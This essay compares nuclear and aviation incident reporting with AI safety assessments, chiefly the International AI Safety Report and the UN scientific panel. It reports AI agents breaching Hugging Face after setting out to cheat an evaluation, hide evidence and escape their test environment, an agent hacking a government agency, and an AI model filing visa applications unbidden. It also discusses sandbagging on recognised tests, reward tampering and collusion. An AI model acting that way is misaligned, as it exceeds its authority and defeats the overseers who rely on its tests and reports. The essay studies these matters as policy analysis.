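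The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* describes peer reviews as the main way WANO's members share experience. A team of specialists, mostly from other operators, spends a few weeks at a plant, watches the staff at work and gives the managers a frank account of the plant's weaknesses. The first review took place in 1992 at Paks in Hungary, a Soviet-designed plant, and by 2003 there had been 200. Reviewers can notice problems that the host would never have written up for the IRS, including habits that have not yet caused an event. WANO keeps the reports confidential, so people who live near a plant cannot find out what the reviewers thought of it.

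WANO's assessment policy applies to every member with a power reactor (WANO, 2015). WANO cannot close a plant, but a company that refused to be assessed by its peers would have to explain why to every other operator, and probably to its insurers and regulator too.

### The duty to investigate air accidents

Aviation has a stronger legal duty to report and investigate accidents than nuclear power, and much more of what investigators find is public. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, and Annex 13 to the convention sets out what states must do after an accident. Accidents include any event in which someone is killed or seriously injured in connection with a flight, or in which the aircraft is substantially damaged or disappears. The state where the accident happens must notify the other states concerned and open an investigation.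 The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative. The investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, and Annex 13 expressly excludes apportioning blame or liability.

The investigating state should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months if possible. If it cannot, it should issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. American investigators took part in India's investigation of the Air India crash at Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025 because the aircraft was American-made, and a preliminary report appeared after a month. But the Flight Safety Foundation noted that the investigation was still under way when ICAO published its figures for 2025, more than a year after the crash.

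The airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), has raised concerns that such delays in investigations hold back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Some states may also lack the means to investigate properly. ICAO audits how well governments oversee aviation safety, and its *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* gives a worldwide average score of 69% for 2025. Shortages of qualified staff and weak inspections were among the main failings. A country with too few inspectors probably also misses some minor accidents and incidents.

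### Accidents per million departures

ICAO releases a safety report every year. The latest came out on 23 July 2026, as Masson (2026), in *ICAO Analysis Reveals Major Priorities for Air Transport Safety*, records, nearly seven months after the end of the year it covers. It counts accidents to larger aeroplanes, those above 5,700 kg, on scheduled commercial flights. In 2025 there were 85 accidents in 38 million flights:

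85 accidents ÷ 38 million departures = 2.2 accidents per million departures

One could easily misread a long-term trend without dividing accidents by flights. Suppose accidents double from 50 to 100 a year while flights quadruple from 10 million to 40 million. The accident rate would halve, from 5 per million flights to 2.5, so passengers would be safer than before despite the higher count.

Departures are a good denominator for aviation accident rates because much of the risk comes at take-off and landing, so a ten-hour flight is not ten times as dangerous as a one-hour flight. Other denominators can show a different trend. Between 2024 and 2025, ICAO recorded a fall in fatal accidents from 10 to 4, and the rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. Yet deaths rose from 296 to 387, and the death rate rose from 65 to 78 per billion passengers. The Ahmedabad crash alone killed 260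 people. A report needs both measures because a single disaster can account for most of a year's deaths while barely affecting the accident rate.

The overall accident rate fell from 2.6 per million in 2024 to 2.2 in 2025, as the number of accidents went from 95 to 85. ICAO presents this as progress, but luck could account for it. If accidents are independent of one another, the difference between two yearly counts typically varies by about the square root of their sum:

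√(95 + 85) ≈ 13

A fall of 10 is within that range. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the previous year's increase of 29, from 66 accidents in 2023 to 95 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025). Severe AI incidents may also be rare enough at first that a report would need several years of data to show a trend.

IATA's accident figures differ considerably from ICAO's. For 2025, IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents, or 1.32 per million flights. IATA's total of 38.7 million flights is almost the same as ICAO's 38 million, so the difference comes from what they count. ICAO includes accidents in which, for example, turbulence seriously injures a passenger but leaves the aircraft intact, while IATA mainly counts accidents that cause major damage to the aircraft. Yet IATA lists eight fatal accidents to ICAO's four, probably because it also covers some cargo and charter flights. IATA recorded no accidents in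 2025 in which pilots lost control in flight, whereas ICAO attributes nearly a third of the fatal accidents in its high-risk categories to that cause.

Accident rates calculated by IATA's and ICAO's methods differ by a factor of 1.7, so comparing one airline's IATA rate with another's ICAO rate could be seriously misleading. Both series do show a lower rate in 2025 than in 2024. Aviation's rates differ this much despite a treaty definition of an accident and decades of practice, so rates from AI developers who each chose their own definition would probably differ far more.

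### Reporting a near miss without losing one's licence

Investigators learn of most crashes even if nobody reports them, but a near miss may be known only to the crew. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system through which it could easily warn TWA's.

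The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Analysts read them, sometimes telephone the reporter for details, and remove identifying information. They send urgent warnings to those who can fix the problem and put a selection of the anonymous reports in a public database.

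The reporter also gets some protection from punishment. The FAA may not use the reports as evidence against the people who file them, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot acted inadvertently, reported within ten days and has no recent record of violations, though it can still formally find that the pilot broke a rule. This arrangement seems sensible, because the regulator gives up some punishments but hears about many mistakes it would otherwise have missed.

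The reports can reveal a hazard, such as a confusing approach chart, but they cannot show how often it occurs, because nobody knows what share of near misses people report. NASA cautions against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. Measuring that requires systematic monitoring.

### What AI would have to do without

Nuclear operators and airlines need a licence to operate. A regulator can send inspectors to look for concealed accidents, and can close a reactor or ground an airline if the operator conceals one. AI developers in the United States and the European Union need no licence to train or release a frontier model, although new laws require some of them to report serious incidents. The lack of licences would also weaken an AI version of NASA's scheme. Pilots file reports partly because this may save them from a licence suspension. AI engineers have no licence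 to protect and may be more afraid of losing their jobs or breaking a confidentiality agreement, so the scheme would have to protect them from their employers instead.

AI also has no agreed severity scale. INES can use physical quantities, such as a radiation dose or the amount of material released, but no single unit covers AI incidents, which include stolen data, lost money, injuries and agents that exceed their instructions. INES's defence-in-depth criteria would be easier to adapt, because they assess which safeguards failed and which remained. For the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed on a live government website, a rater could ask which remaining safeguards could have stopped them from being processed. But an AI scale could not copy INES's exclusion of malicious acts without leaving out much of what people fear, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Its designers would also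 have to decide how to treat an agent that breaks into a company's systems without being told to.

Every nuclear operator has a financial interest in the safety of the worst one. An American law, the Price-Anderson Act, requires the owners of all the country's power reactors to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, and the bill can exceed $150 million per reactor. The political response to an accident can cost operators even more. After Fukushima, Germany permanently closed eight reactors, and by May 2012 Japan had none running. AI developers have no common insurance pool, and one company's accident may send customers to its competitors. There are some signs that governments will hold developers jointly responsible, since the White House task force that demanded immediate disclosure in October 2026 addressed developers generally, but this is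 a much weaker incentive than paying for a rival's accident.

Direct competitors can still share information about failures. Airlines compete on price, but they fly the same few types of aircraft, so a defect that one airline finds is likely to exist in the others' fleets. AI developers, by contrast, each build their own models and keep the details secret, so a candid incident report might help a competitor as well as prevent another incident. Reports would probably be easier to share if they focused on problems that developers have in common, such as how an agent got out of a test environment or obtained a password, and left out how the company trained the model.

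Finally, AI has no unit of activity as easy to count as a flight. Airports and air traffic controllers also record departures, so an airline could not greatly inflate its count to improve its accident rate. Nuclear operators can count the hours a reactor runs, and WANO's indicators include unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, a little under a year of continuous running. The electricity grid provides an independent check on those hours. In AI, usually only the developer knows how many sessions its agents ran, and a session can last seconds or most of a day.

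The choice of unit could reverse the trend. Suppose a developer's agents run 10 million sessions in each of two years, but the average session grows from 6 minutes to an hour as the agents take on longer tasks. If unauthorised actions rise from 100 to 300, the rate per session triples while the rate per hour falls by 70%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 100 | 300 |
| Per million sessions | 10 | 30 |
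| Per million hours | 100 | 30 |

The rate per session has tripled, while the rate per hour has fallen by 70%. Both figures are correct, and a developer free to choose would presumably publish only the hourly rate. A pooled report could prevent this by requiring both rates.

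## The International AI Safety Report

Frontier AI already has a recurring international assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. Independent experts write it with administrative support from the British government, and nobody collects new data for it. It is much more like the IPCC's reports than the WMO's yearly indicators or the nuclear and aviation systems.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

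The series began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN backed a scientific report on advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, became its chair. Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, names the IPCC as its inspiration. Five issues had appeared by February 2026:

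| Date | Issue | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul summit |
| 29 January 2025 | First report | Paris summit |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | Capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | Second report | New Delhi summit |

The interim report was rushed. In *Call for applications writing for Yoshua Bengio's report on AI safety*, Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, sought people who had nearly finished a PhD, or had more experience, to draft sections of one to ten pages. It expected the drafting to take one or two weeks of full-time work in March 2024, and the report came out in May. The later editions were larger and took longer to produce. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) mentions a team of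 96 experts for the first full report. Planning for the next one took from February to July 2025, and the finished report had 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A third edition seems likely, but the organisers do not appear to have announced one. The British science ministry says on its page for DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that future reports will appear on the series' own website. All three reports so far came out shortly before a summit, and the next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss communications office does not mention the report in its announcement, BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). If the organisers wait for Geneva, the third edition will come out more than 16 months after the second, although the report is usually called annual.

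The IPCC has member governments, a budget and elected officers, so its next assessment does not depend on a conference host's enthusiasm. The AI summits have much weaker institutions. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas that each host sets. A future host with other priorities could easily let the International AI Safety Report lapse.

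### Who writes it and who has the last word

More than 30 people wrote the second report, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. The often-cited figure of "over 100 experts" also includes advisers and government nominees. The senior advisers disagree about a great deal. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards it as a normal technology that will spread gradually.

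Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 nations each nominated one member, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a notice on Bengio's website. Some nominees run research institutes. Germany, for example, nominated Antonio Krüger, the head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI, *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, 2026).

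China and India each nominated a member, but the United States is missing from the list. This is a serious gap, because American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, according to UN panel figures reproduced in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026). The 18 industry reviewers do include the American companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer.

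The report goes through two rounds of review. Outside specialists first comment on early drafts about their subjects. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then comment on a combined draft. The writing team, led by the chair, has full discretion over the content. It considers the comments and adopts them "where appropriate", so OpenAI or the Chinese nominee can object to a sentence but cannot remove it.

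This is the main difference from the IPCC, whose government delegates approve each line of the summary. Skipping that step saves a good deal of time. The second report came out two months after its data cutoff, while the IPCC's 2021 volume took about six months. But no government has committed itself to the findings. Bengio and colleagues say in their disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and a minister who dislikes a conclusion can cite that disclaimer.

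Britain is much more involved than any other government. It commissioned the series, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report in *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, and the secretariat is in its AI Security Institute. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff listed in the second report come from the institute, and the other five from Mila. Nothing suggests that British officials have dictated the findings. The dependence on Britain matters more for the report's survival, since the report could lose most of its staff if British policy changed.

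### Published evidence only

The writers cannot require developers to share data. The governments at Bletchley asked for a report but did not require companies to contribute to it. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models itself, but the second report draws on published evidence, so it did not use the institute's unpublished results.

Companies therefore decide much of what the writers can know about their models. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues could report this decision because the companies had announced it, but they could not demand the test results or find out whether another company had released a model with similar results and no extra safeguards. Much of the report's evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use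 AI in cyberattacks also comes from security analyses by AI companies. A company that looked for misuse less carefully, or published less of what it found, would contribute less evidence.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and developers' incentives to keep important information proprietary. They also warn of an "evaluation gap" between a model's results in pre-release tests and its real-world performance. They have fairly strong evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for risks that depend on future capabilities they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Each section lists evidence gaps for researchers to fill.

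Better access to company data would close only some of these gaps. To measure AI-assisted fraud, developers could count the accounts they closed for attempting it, and banks could report the losses. Researchers would find it harder to settle whether AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders, because many victims never learn which tools an attacker used. Usage data would not show how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still prevents people from making biological weapons, so that question needs separate research.

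A synthesis is also limited to the methods of existing studies. Bengio and colleagues find that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), the press release for the same report, puts the figure at "multiple hours". Both can be right if, as seems likely, the lower figure requires the agent to succeed much more often. An official who compared the half-hour figure from one edition with a multi-hour figure from the next would see a large jump even if AI agents had not improved. A pooled report could avoid this by fixing the success rate in advance.

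The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps experts from so many countries work on one text. However, one heading in the summary states that layering several safeguards makes risk management more robust, which few readers would take as neutral. Journalists also tend to turn options into advice. After a presentation of the report at Daystar University in Kenya, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* listed finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do as something the report "proposes". In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that the slow progress on managing risks left it to policymakers to act.

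### How quickly the findings age

The second report's cutoff at the end of November 2025 was only two months before its release, a short delay for a text of 220 pages. To see what it costs, suppose that some measure of capability, such as the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, doubles at a steady pace. The best systems will then have moved ahead of the text by this factor:

factor = 2^(months since the cutoff ÷ months per doubling)

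The UN panel gives a range of four to seven months per doubling. At four months, the factor was 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, on release, and would be 2^(14/4), or about 11, a year later.

| Date | Months since cutoff | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, February 2026 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| UN panel's report, July 2026 | 7 | 3.4 | 2 |
| One year after release, February 2027 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
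| Just before the Geneva summit, June 2027 | 18.5 | 25 | 6 |

Most of the ageing happens after publication. Even if the writers had published on the day of the cutoff, the factors would still be 8 and 3.3 a year later. Publishing more often would therefore help much more than editing faster.

If the length of the report's half-hour programming tasks grew by these factors, agents would handle two-hour tasks equally reliably by February 2027 at the slower pace, or nearly six-hour tasks at the faster one. Bengio and colleagues put the length at under ten minutes a year before it reached half an hour. It had therefore at least tripled in that year, which implies a doubling every seven and a half months or less.

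These factors apply to one kind of capability, and an agent that can work eleven times as long is not eleven times as dangerous. But they understate the delay for other evidence, because even a study published just before the cutoff may cover older models. The second report lists Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, as an example of a language system, though outside researchers could hardly have studied its effects on users by the end of that month. For many harms, the report's evidence is about models from a year or two earlier.

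Some of the report's February 2026 findings already look dated. Its most impressive mathematics result was a gold-medal score on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Five months later, the UN panel reported a score of 88% on FrontierMath, which includes research-level problems. A reader still relying on the olympiad result by then would have badly underestimated the best systems.

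Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government agency. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* calls this the first known case of a rogue AI attacking a government agency. OpenAI's agents also breached Hugging Face that summer. The finding may still be strictly correct, because neither event meets the definition unless people had no clear way to stop the agents. But an official who took it to mean that agents could not yet break into other organisations on their own initiative would have been wrong within months.

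Other statements are dated but still true. The report gives a figure of at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, which The Standard repeated. Because the figure is a minimum, it will probably stay true for years, but it will become less informative. Even the report's own introduction mentions almost a billion people using general-purpose AI in their daily lives.

The findings about why AI risk is hard to measure, such as models' growing ability to recognise tests, should stay relevant for longer because they do not depend on a particular score. The second report also includes forecasts and four OECD scenarios for the years to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. These help keep the report useful as it ages, because a reader in 2027 can check which scenario events have followed instead of taking the description of 2025 as current.

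### Short updates between the full reports

When the report's writers published the First Key Update in October 2025, they argued in an opinion piece for Transformer that AI was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report". That update covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second key update* (2025), which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources hosts, covered safeguards and risk management.

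Short updates at regular intervals could greatly reduce the ageing. If the team published one every four months, each covering evidence up to a month before release, the latest text would never be more than five months behind. The worst factors would then be 2.4 with a four-month doubling and 1.6 with a seven-month doubling, compared with 11 and 4 for a yearly report with a two-month delay.

The updates were unevenly spaced. The first appeared eight and a half months after the January 2025 report, and the second only ten weeks before the next full report. In September 2025 the January text was still the latest available, but three issues then appeared in less than four months, the last in February 2026. The team does not seem to have published another update since then, even though some of the most serious AI incidents so far occurred in the summer of 2026.

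An update also takes time from people who mostly have other jobs, and it can cover only part of the subject. The 2025 updates sensibly split the work, with one covering capabilities and the other safeguards. Capabilities change fastest and probably deserve the most frequent updates. A chapter on the labour market could wait for the full report, since employment statistics take months to appear.

Publishing more often would not bring in facts that developers or governments have yet to disclose. The intrusion at the Australian agency took place in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at the UN General Assembly in September. A July update based on published evidence would have missed it. The writers could have included it only if someone had been required to tell them about it.

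### Which risks belong in the report

The first report also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the second and concentrated on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept criminal use, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy.

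This choice revives a dispute that predates the report. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the event neglected people whom AI was already harming. An assessment of biological weapons does little for a worker rejected by a biased hiring system. A similar tension appears in the second report, which has no separate section on inclusion or on fair access to computing power and data. In a foreword to that report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, writes that AI safety is closely tied to both for India and the Global South.

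Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for the narrower scope. The first is that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, so policymakers most need careful analysis there. The second is that other bodies cover the wider effects of AI, in particular the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The second reason has become stronger since February, as The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* lists human rights, democracy and the environment among the panel's themes. The first is only partly convincing. Uncertainty makes expert judgement more valuable, but it also means that the report concentrates on questions where published evidence is thinnest and the writers' own views matter most.

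The omission of concentration of power is harder to defend. Bengio told Transformer that people pay too little attention to how AI could help companies build monopolies or help politicians strengthen their hold on power against opponents. Vaishnaw writes in the foreword that the edition reviews this subject, but none of the eight risk sections in the table of contents is about it. Concentration of power is certainly an emerging risk in the ordinary sense of the term, and frontier developers are central to it.

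Changes in scope also make it hard to track a risk from year to year. The 2025 report covered bias, but a government could not learn from the 2026 edition whether the problem had improved. It could turn to the UN panel, but the panel has different members and its own rules for agreeing on a text, so a difference between the two accounts might be due to the members or the rules rather than any change in AI systems.

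## The UN scientific panel on AI

Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a legal duty to report every year. The UN General Assembly created the panel with resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, so the panel's next report does not depend on a summit host's interest or on one government's staff. The panel has no better access to evidence than the International AI Safety Report, because both can only analyse research that others have published.

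### What the General Assembly set up

The resolution provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they must write a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. They present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that the same resolution created, and can also write thematic briefs between reports.

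The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the appointments were contentious. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 names, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

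This objection does not fit the panel well, since the panel cannot issue rules, inspect companies or tell governments what to do. The Americans had more reason to worry about how others might use its findings. Governments that want stricter rules will probably cite those findings, much as climate negotiators cite the IPCC.

Despite the vote, the panel has two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. They do not represent the US government, so it cannot recall them. The panel's members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two each, the most that the resolution allows for any nationality. But American institutions produced more than half of the notable AI models of 2025, and the US government is unlikely to press its companies to help a panel it rejects.

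### Three months to write a report

The members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July. In the roughly three months between, they held a three-day plenary in person and more than 60 virtual meetings, or between four and five a week. Planning the International AI Safety Report took longer than those three months.

The panel had a lot of help from the UN. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, coordinates its secretariat. According to the preliminary report, nine rapporteurs, who usually record and summarise discussions, came from five UN bodies, including UNESCO, the human rights office and the Department of Peace Operations. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the panel on wording and to the university on administrative matters.

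Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, contributed money or services. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them. The panel's funding is less secure than its mandate because donors can stop giving at any time.

The report has 58 pages and 386 references, each about a quarter of the number in the second International AI Safety Report. It cites a Mozilla post from May 2026, so its newest evidence was at most two months old on release. The text shows signs of haste. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous", and the benchmark chart has two titles with different end dates.

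Another slip affects the substance. The panel writes in one passage that the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography are women, and in another that 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women. These statements describe different sets of videos, since deepfake videos also include faked speeches by politicians. An outside reviewer would probably have asked which set the 99% refers to. The panel plans wider consultation with outside experts, but says it will build on the preliminary report.

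### Why test results can mislead

The panel's chapter on evaluation is the most useful part of its report for anyone designing a pooled report. The panel compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which already have standardised, independent assessment, and concludes that assurance of AI safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Some developers have restricted the release of models that exceeded their internal risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

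A model could still mislead independent testers. If it recognises a test, it might deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous capabilities, either on instruction or on its own. If models from ten developers did this, all ten developers could truthfully report finding no dangerous capability, and a pooled report would repeat all ten mistakes.

The UN panel describes two ways to look for such behaviour. Testers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before answering, though this works only if those steps reflect how the model reached its answer. They can also train a classifier on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a question. The classifier learns which patterns go with honest or dishonest answers and can then flag suspicious answers in later tests. Outside testers can use one on a closed model only if the developer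 gives them much deeper access than ordinary customers have.

Agents make evaluation harder. The panel argues that testers should evaluate the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its environment and its users. The same model may be harmless in a chat window and dangerous with a stored password and an internet connection. Several agents can also fail together in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal, for instance by colluding. A pooled report would miss both problems if it listed only one score per model. It would have to describe the software and tools used to run each model and include some tests with many agents.

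Language matters too. Models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, according to research that the panel cites. An indicator based only on English would therefore look too reassuring. A global average would have a different flaw, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model answers 4% of harmful requests in English and 12% in other languages. If a tenth of all requests are in other languages, the overall rate is:

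0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%

If that share grows to three tenths, the rate becomes:

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 12% = 6.4%

The indicator has risen by a third although the model has not changed. A report could avoid this by publishing a separate rate for each language, or by keeping the mix of languages the same from year to year.

The panel favours dynamic tests as a remedy for outdated ones. In a dynamic test, a model carries out a task in a working environment instead of answering a fixed list of questions. Dynamic tests are harder to memorise but cost more to build, and few organisations have paid for them. The panel also wants measurement to continue after release, using anonymised usage data from developers, incident reports and outcomes reported by users.

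### What nobody has measured

The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions: economy-wide productivity, the labour market, chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors, environmental costs, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and the effects on individuals and communities.

Pooled data would help with some of these much more than with others. Developers and data-centre operators know how much electricity and water they use but lack a common way to measure and report it. That gap looks fairly easy to close. Pooled data would help less with biological misuse. The UN panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Developers' logs don't contain the information needed to determine it, so somebody would have to run experiments.

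Existing studies are hard to compare, including those on the labour market. The panel cites American research that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish research found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the panel gives an age range only for the American figure, so part of the difference could come from which workers the researchers counted.

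A synthesis also cannot sustain a data series by itself. For instance, the panel cites a finding that chatbots gave harmful responses in 9% of interactions in which people sought mental health support. A government would want to know next year whether that figure had fallen, but the panel can report this only if researchers happen to repeat the study in the same way. WMO's editors, by contrast, can count on new thermometer readings every month.

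Governance is among the gaps. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics, and writes that their real-world effects are rarely measured. For some, only inputs are measured, such as money spent or staff trained. The panel warns that governance without measurement risks becoming symbolic. For example, a regulator could count 50 new safety policies in a year without learning whether they had prevented any incidents.

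### Outside the mandate

The resolution excludes military AI, so the panel has concluded that chemical and biological misuse is also outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain. The panel can consider whether a model would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but presumably not whether the same model would help a state's weapons programme. Cyberattacks may be harder to classify, since a criminal gang and a military intelligence service could use the same AI agent to attack the same hospital.

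The exclusion probably made the resolution easier to adopt, because few governments would let a UN body examine their weapons. It also means no panel report can give a complete account of the most dangerous uses of AI.

The panel's lack of any right to data is a more serious limit for a pooled report. The resolution asks the panel to synthesise and analyse existing research. Panel members can ask a developer for incident logs, but the developer can refuse. More staff alone would not enable the panel to publish a pooled report. Governments would also have to require or persuade developers to supply data.

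### The first thematic brief

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly, the panel released its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It covers the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

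The panel's central argument concerns misalignment, in which a capable system consistently acts towards a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. Ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers from missing knowledge, usually become rarer as a system improves, but a misaligned system may become worse because better planning helps it pursue the wrong goal. The panel finds that the agents in this incident set out to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence, and that they escaped their test environment as a step towards that goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the key passages.

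The panel traces such behaviour partly to training. Developers reward a model for high scores, and it may learn to get them without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. In reward tampering, the model interferes with the scoring process itself.

In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel accepts that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The brief identifies failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel is more worried about how developers train agents today. It finds that this training can give an agent goals of its own, and that the agent may then break safety rules it knows about and hide what it does. Better security would largely solve the problem if the security failures fully explained the incident. With agents that have their own goals, it would delay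 the problem, but more capable agents might plan around it.

The incident supports both readings, and the panel does not have to choose between them. But one incident cannot establish how often agents behave like this, and the panel sensibly gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel is less restrained in its press release, where it says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One well-documented breach, even alongside laboratory research, is weak support for such a broad claim, and Common Dreams put the word "unravelling" in its headline.

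The panel's brief defines loss of control more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does. Under the panel's definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they cannot reliably steer, limit or halt it. The report's definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control. An agent that evaded its operators for a week before they shut it down might therefore meet the panel's definition but not the report's, even though Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

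The UN panel's most relevant finding for a pooled report is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Nuclear operators share reports of stuck valves for the same reason. The panel reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, without recommending any.

### Speed and review

METR published its investigation on 26 August, so the panel took less than four weeks to produce a brief that used it. If the members had waited for their next annual report, governments would have received their analysis about eight months later.

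The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for texts it has not yet formally edited. The title is also unsettled, since the panel's web page gives two. The panel will post updates at the same address and list earlier versions below them. This is a reasonable way to publish quickly, provided people cite the version they used. Otherwise two ministries could quote different wording from what looks like the same document.

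| Document | Gap between newest evidence and release | Review | Who settles the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC volume on physical science, 2021 | About six months | More than 78,000 comments before release | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Two months | Two rounds before release | The chair |
| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | Two months at most | Wider consultation to follow | Broad consensus of 40 members |
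| UN thematic brief, September 2026 | Less than four weeks | Released unedited, with updates to follow | The panel |

The preliminary report was hardly more up to date than the International AI Safety Report had been on its release, and it had less outside scrutiny. Working quickly mainly allowed the panel to publish before the Geneva dialogue, which was five days later. Meeting that date would have been a poor reason to skip review in an established series, but in the panel's first year, governments would otherwise have gone into the meeting without a report.

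Fast publication is easier to defend for the brief than for the annual report. A single incident has a limited set of facts, and OpenAI, Hugging Face or METR could quickly point out an error. A claim about the world's labour markets is much harder to check, and few readers have the expertise to spot an error in it. The panel could keep publishing its briefs quickly and spend more time on outside review of the annual report.

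### Independent of whom?

Guterres introduced the panel as the first global, "fully independent" scientific body of its kind. Its members are formally independent of governments. As UN experts on mission, they have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Governments voted on the list of members but do not approve the panel's text. The panel said in its September press release that its findings are also not subject to UN review or approval.

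This distance makes it easier for governments to ignore the findings, because they had no part in them. No delegation has agreed to any of the text of the preliminary report. The Global Dialogue lets governments discuss the findings but does not commit them to any.

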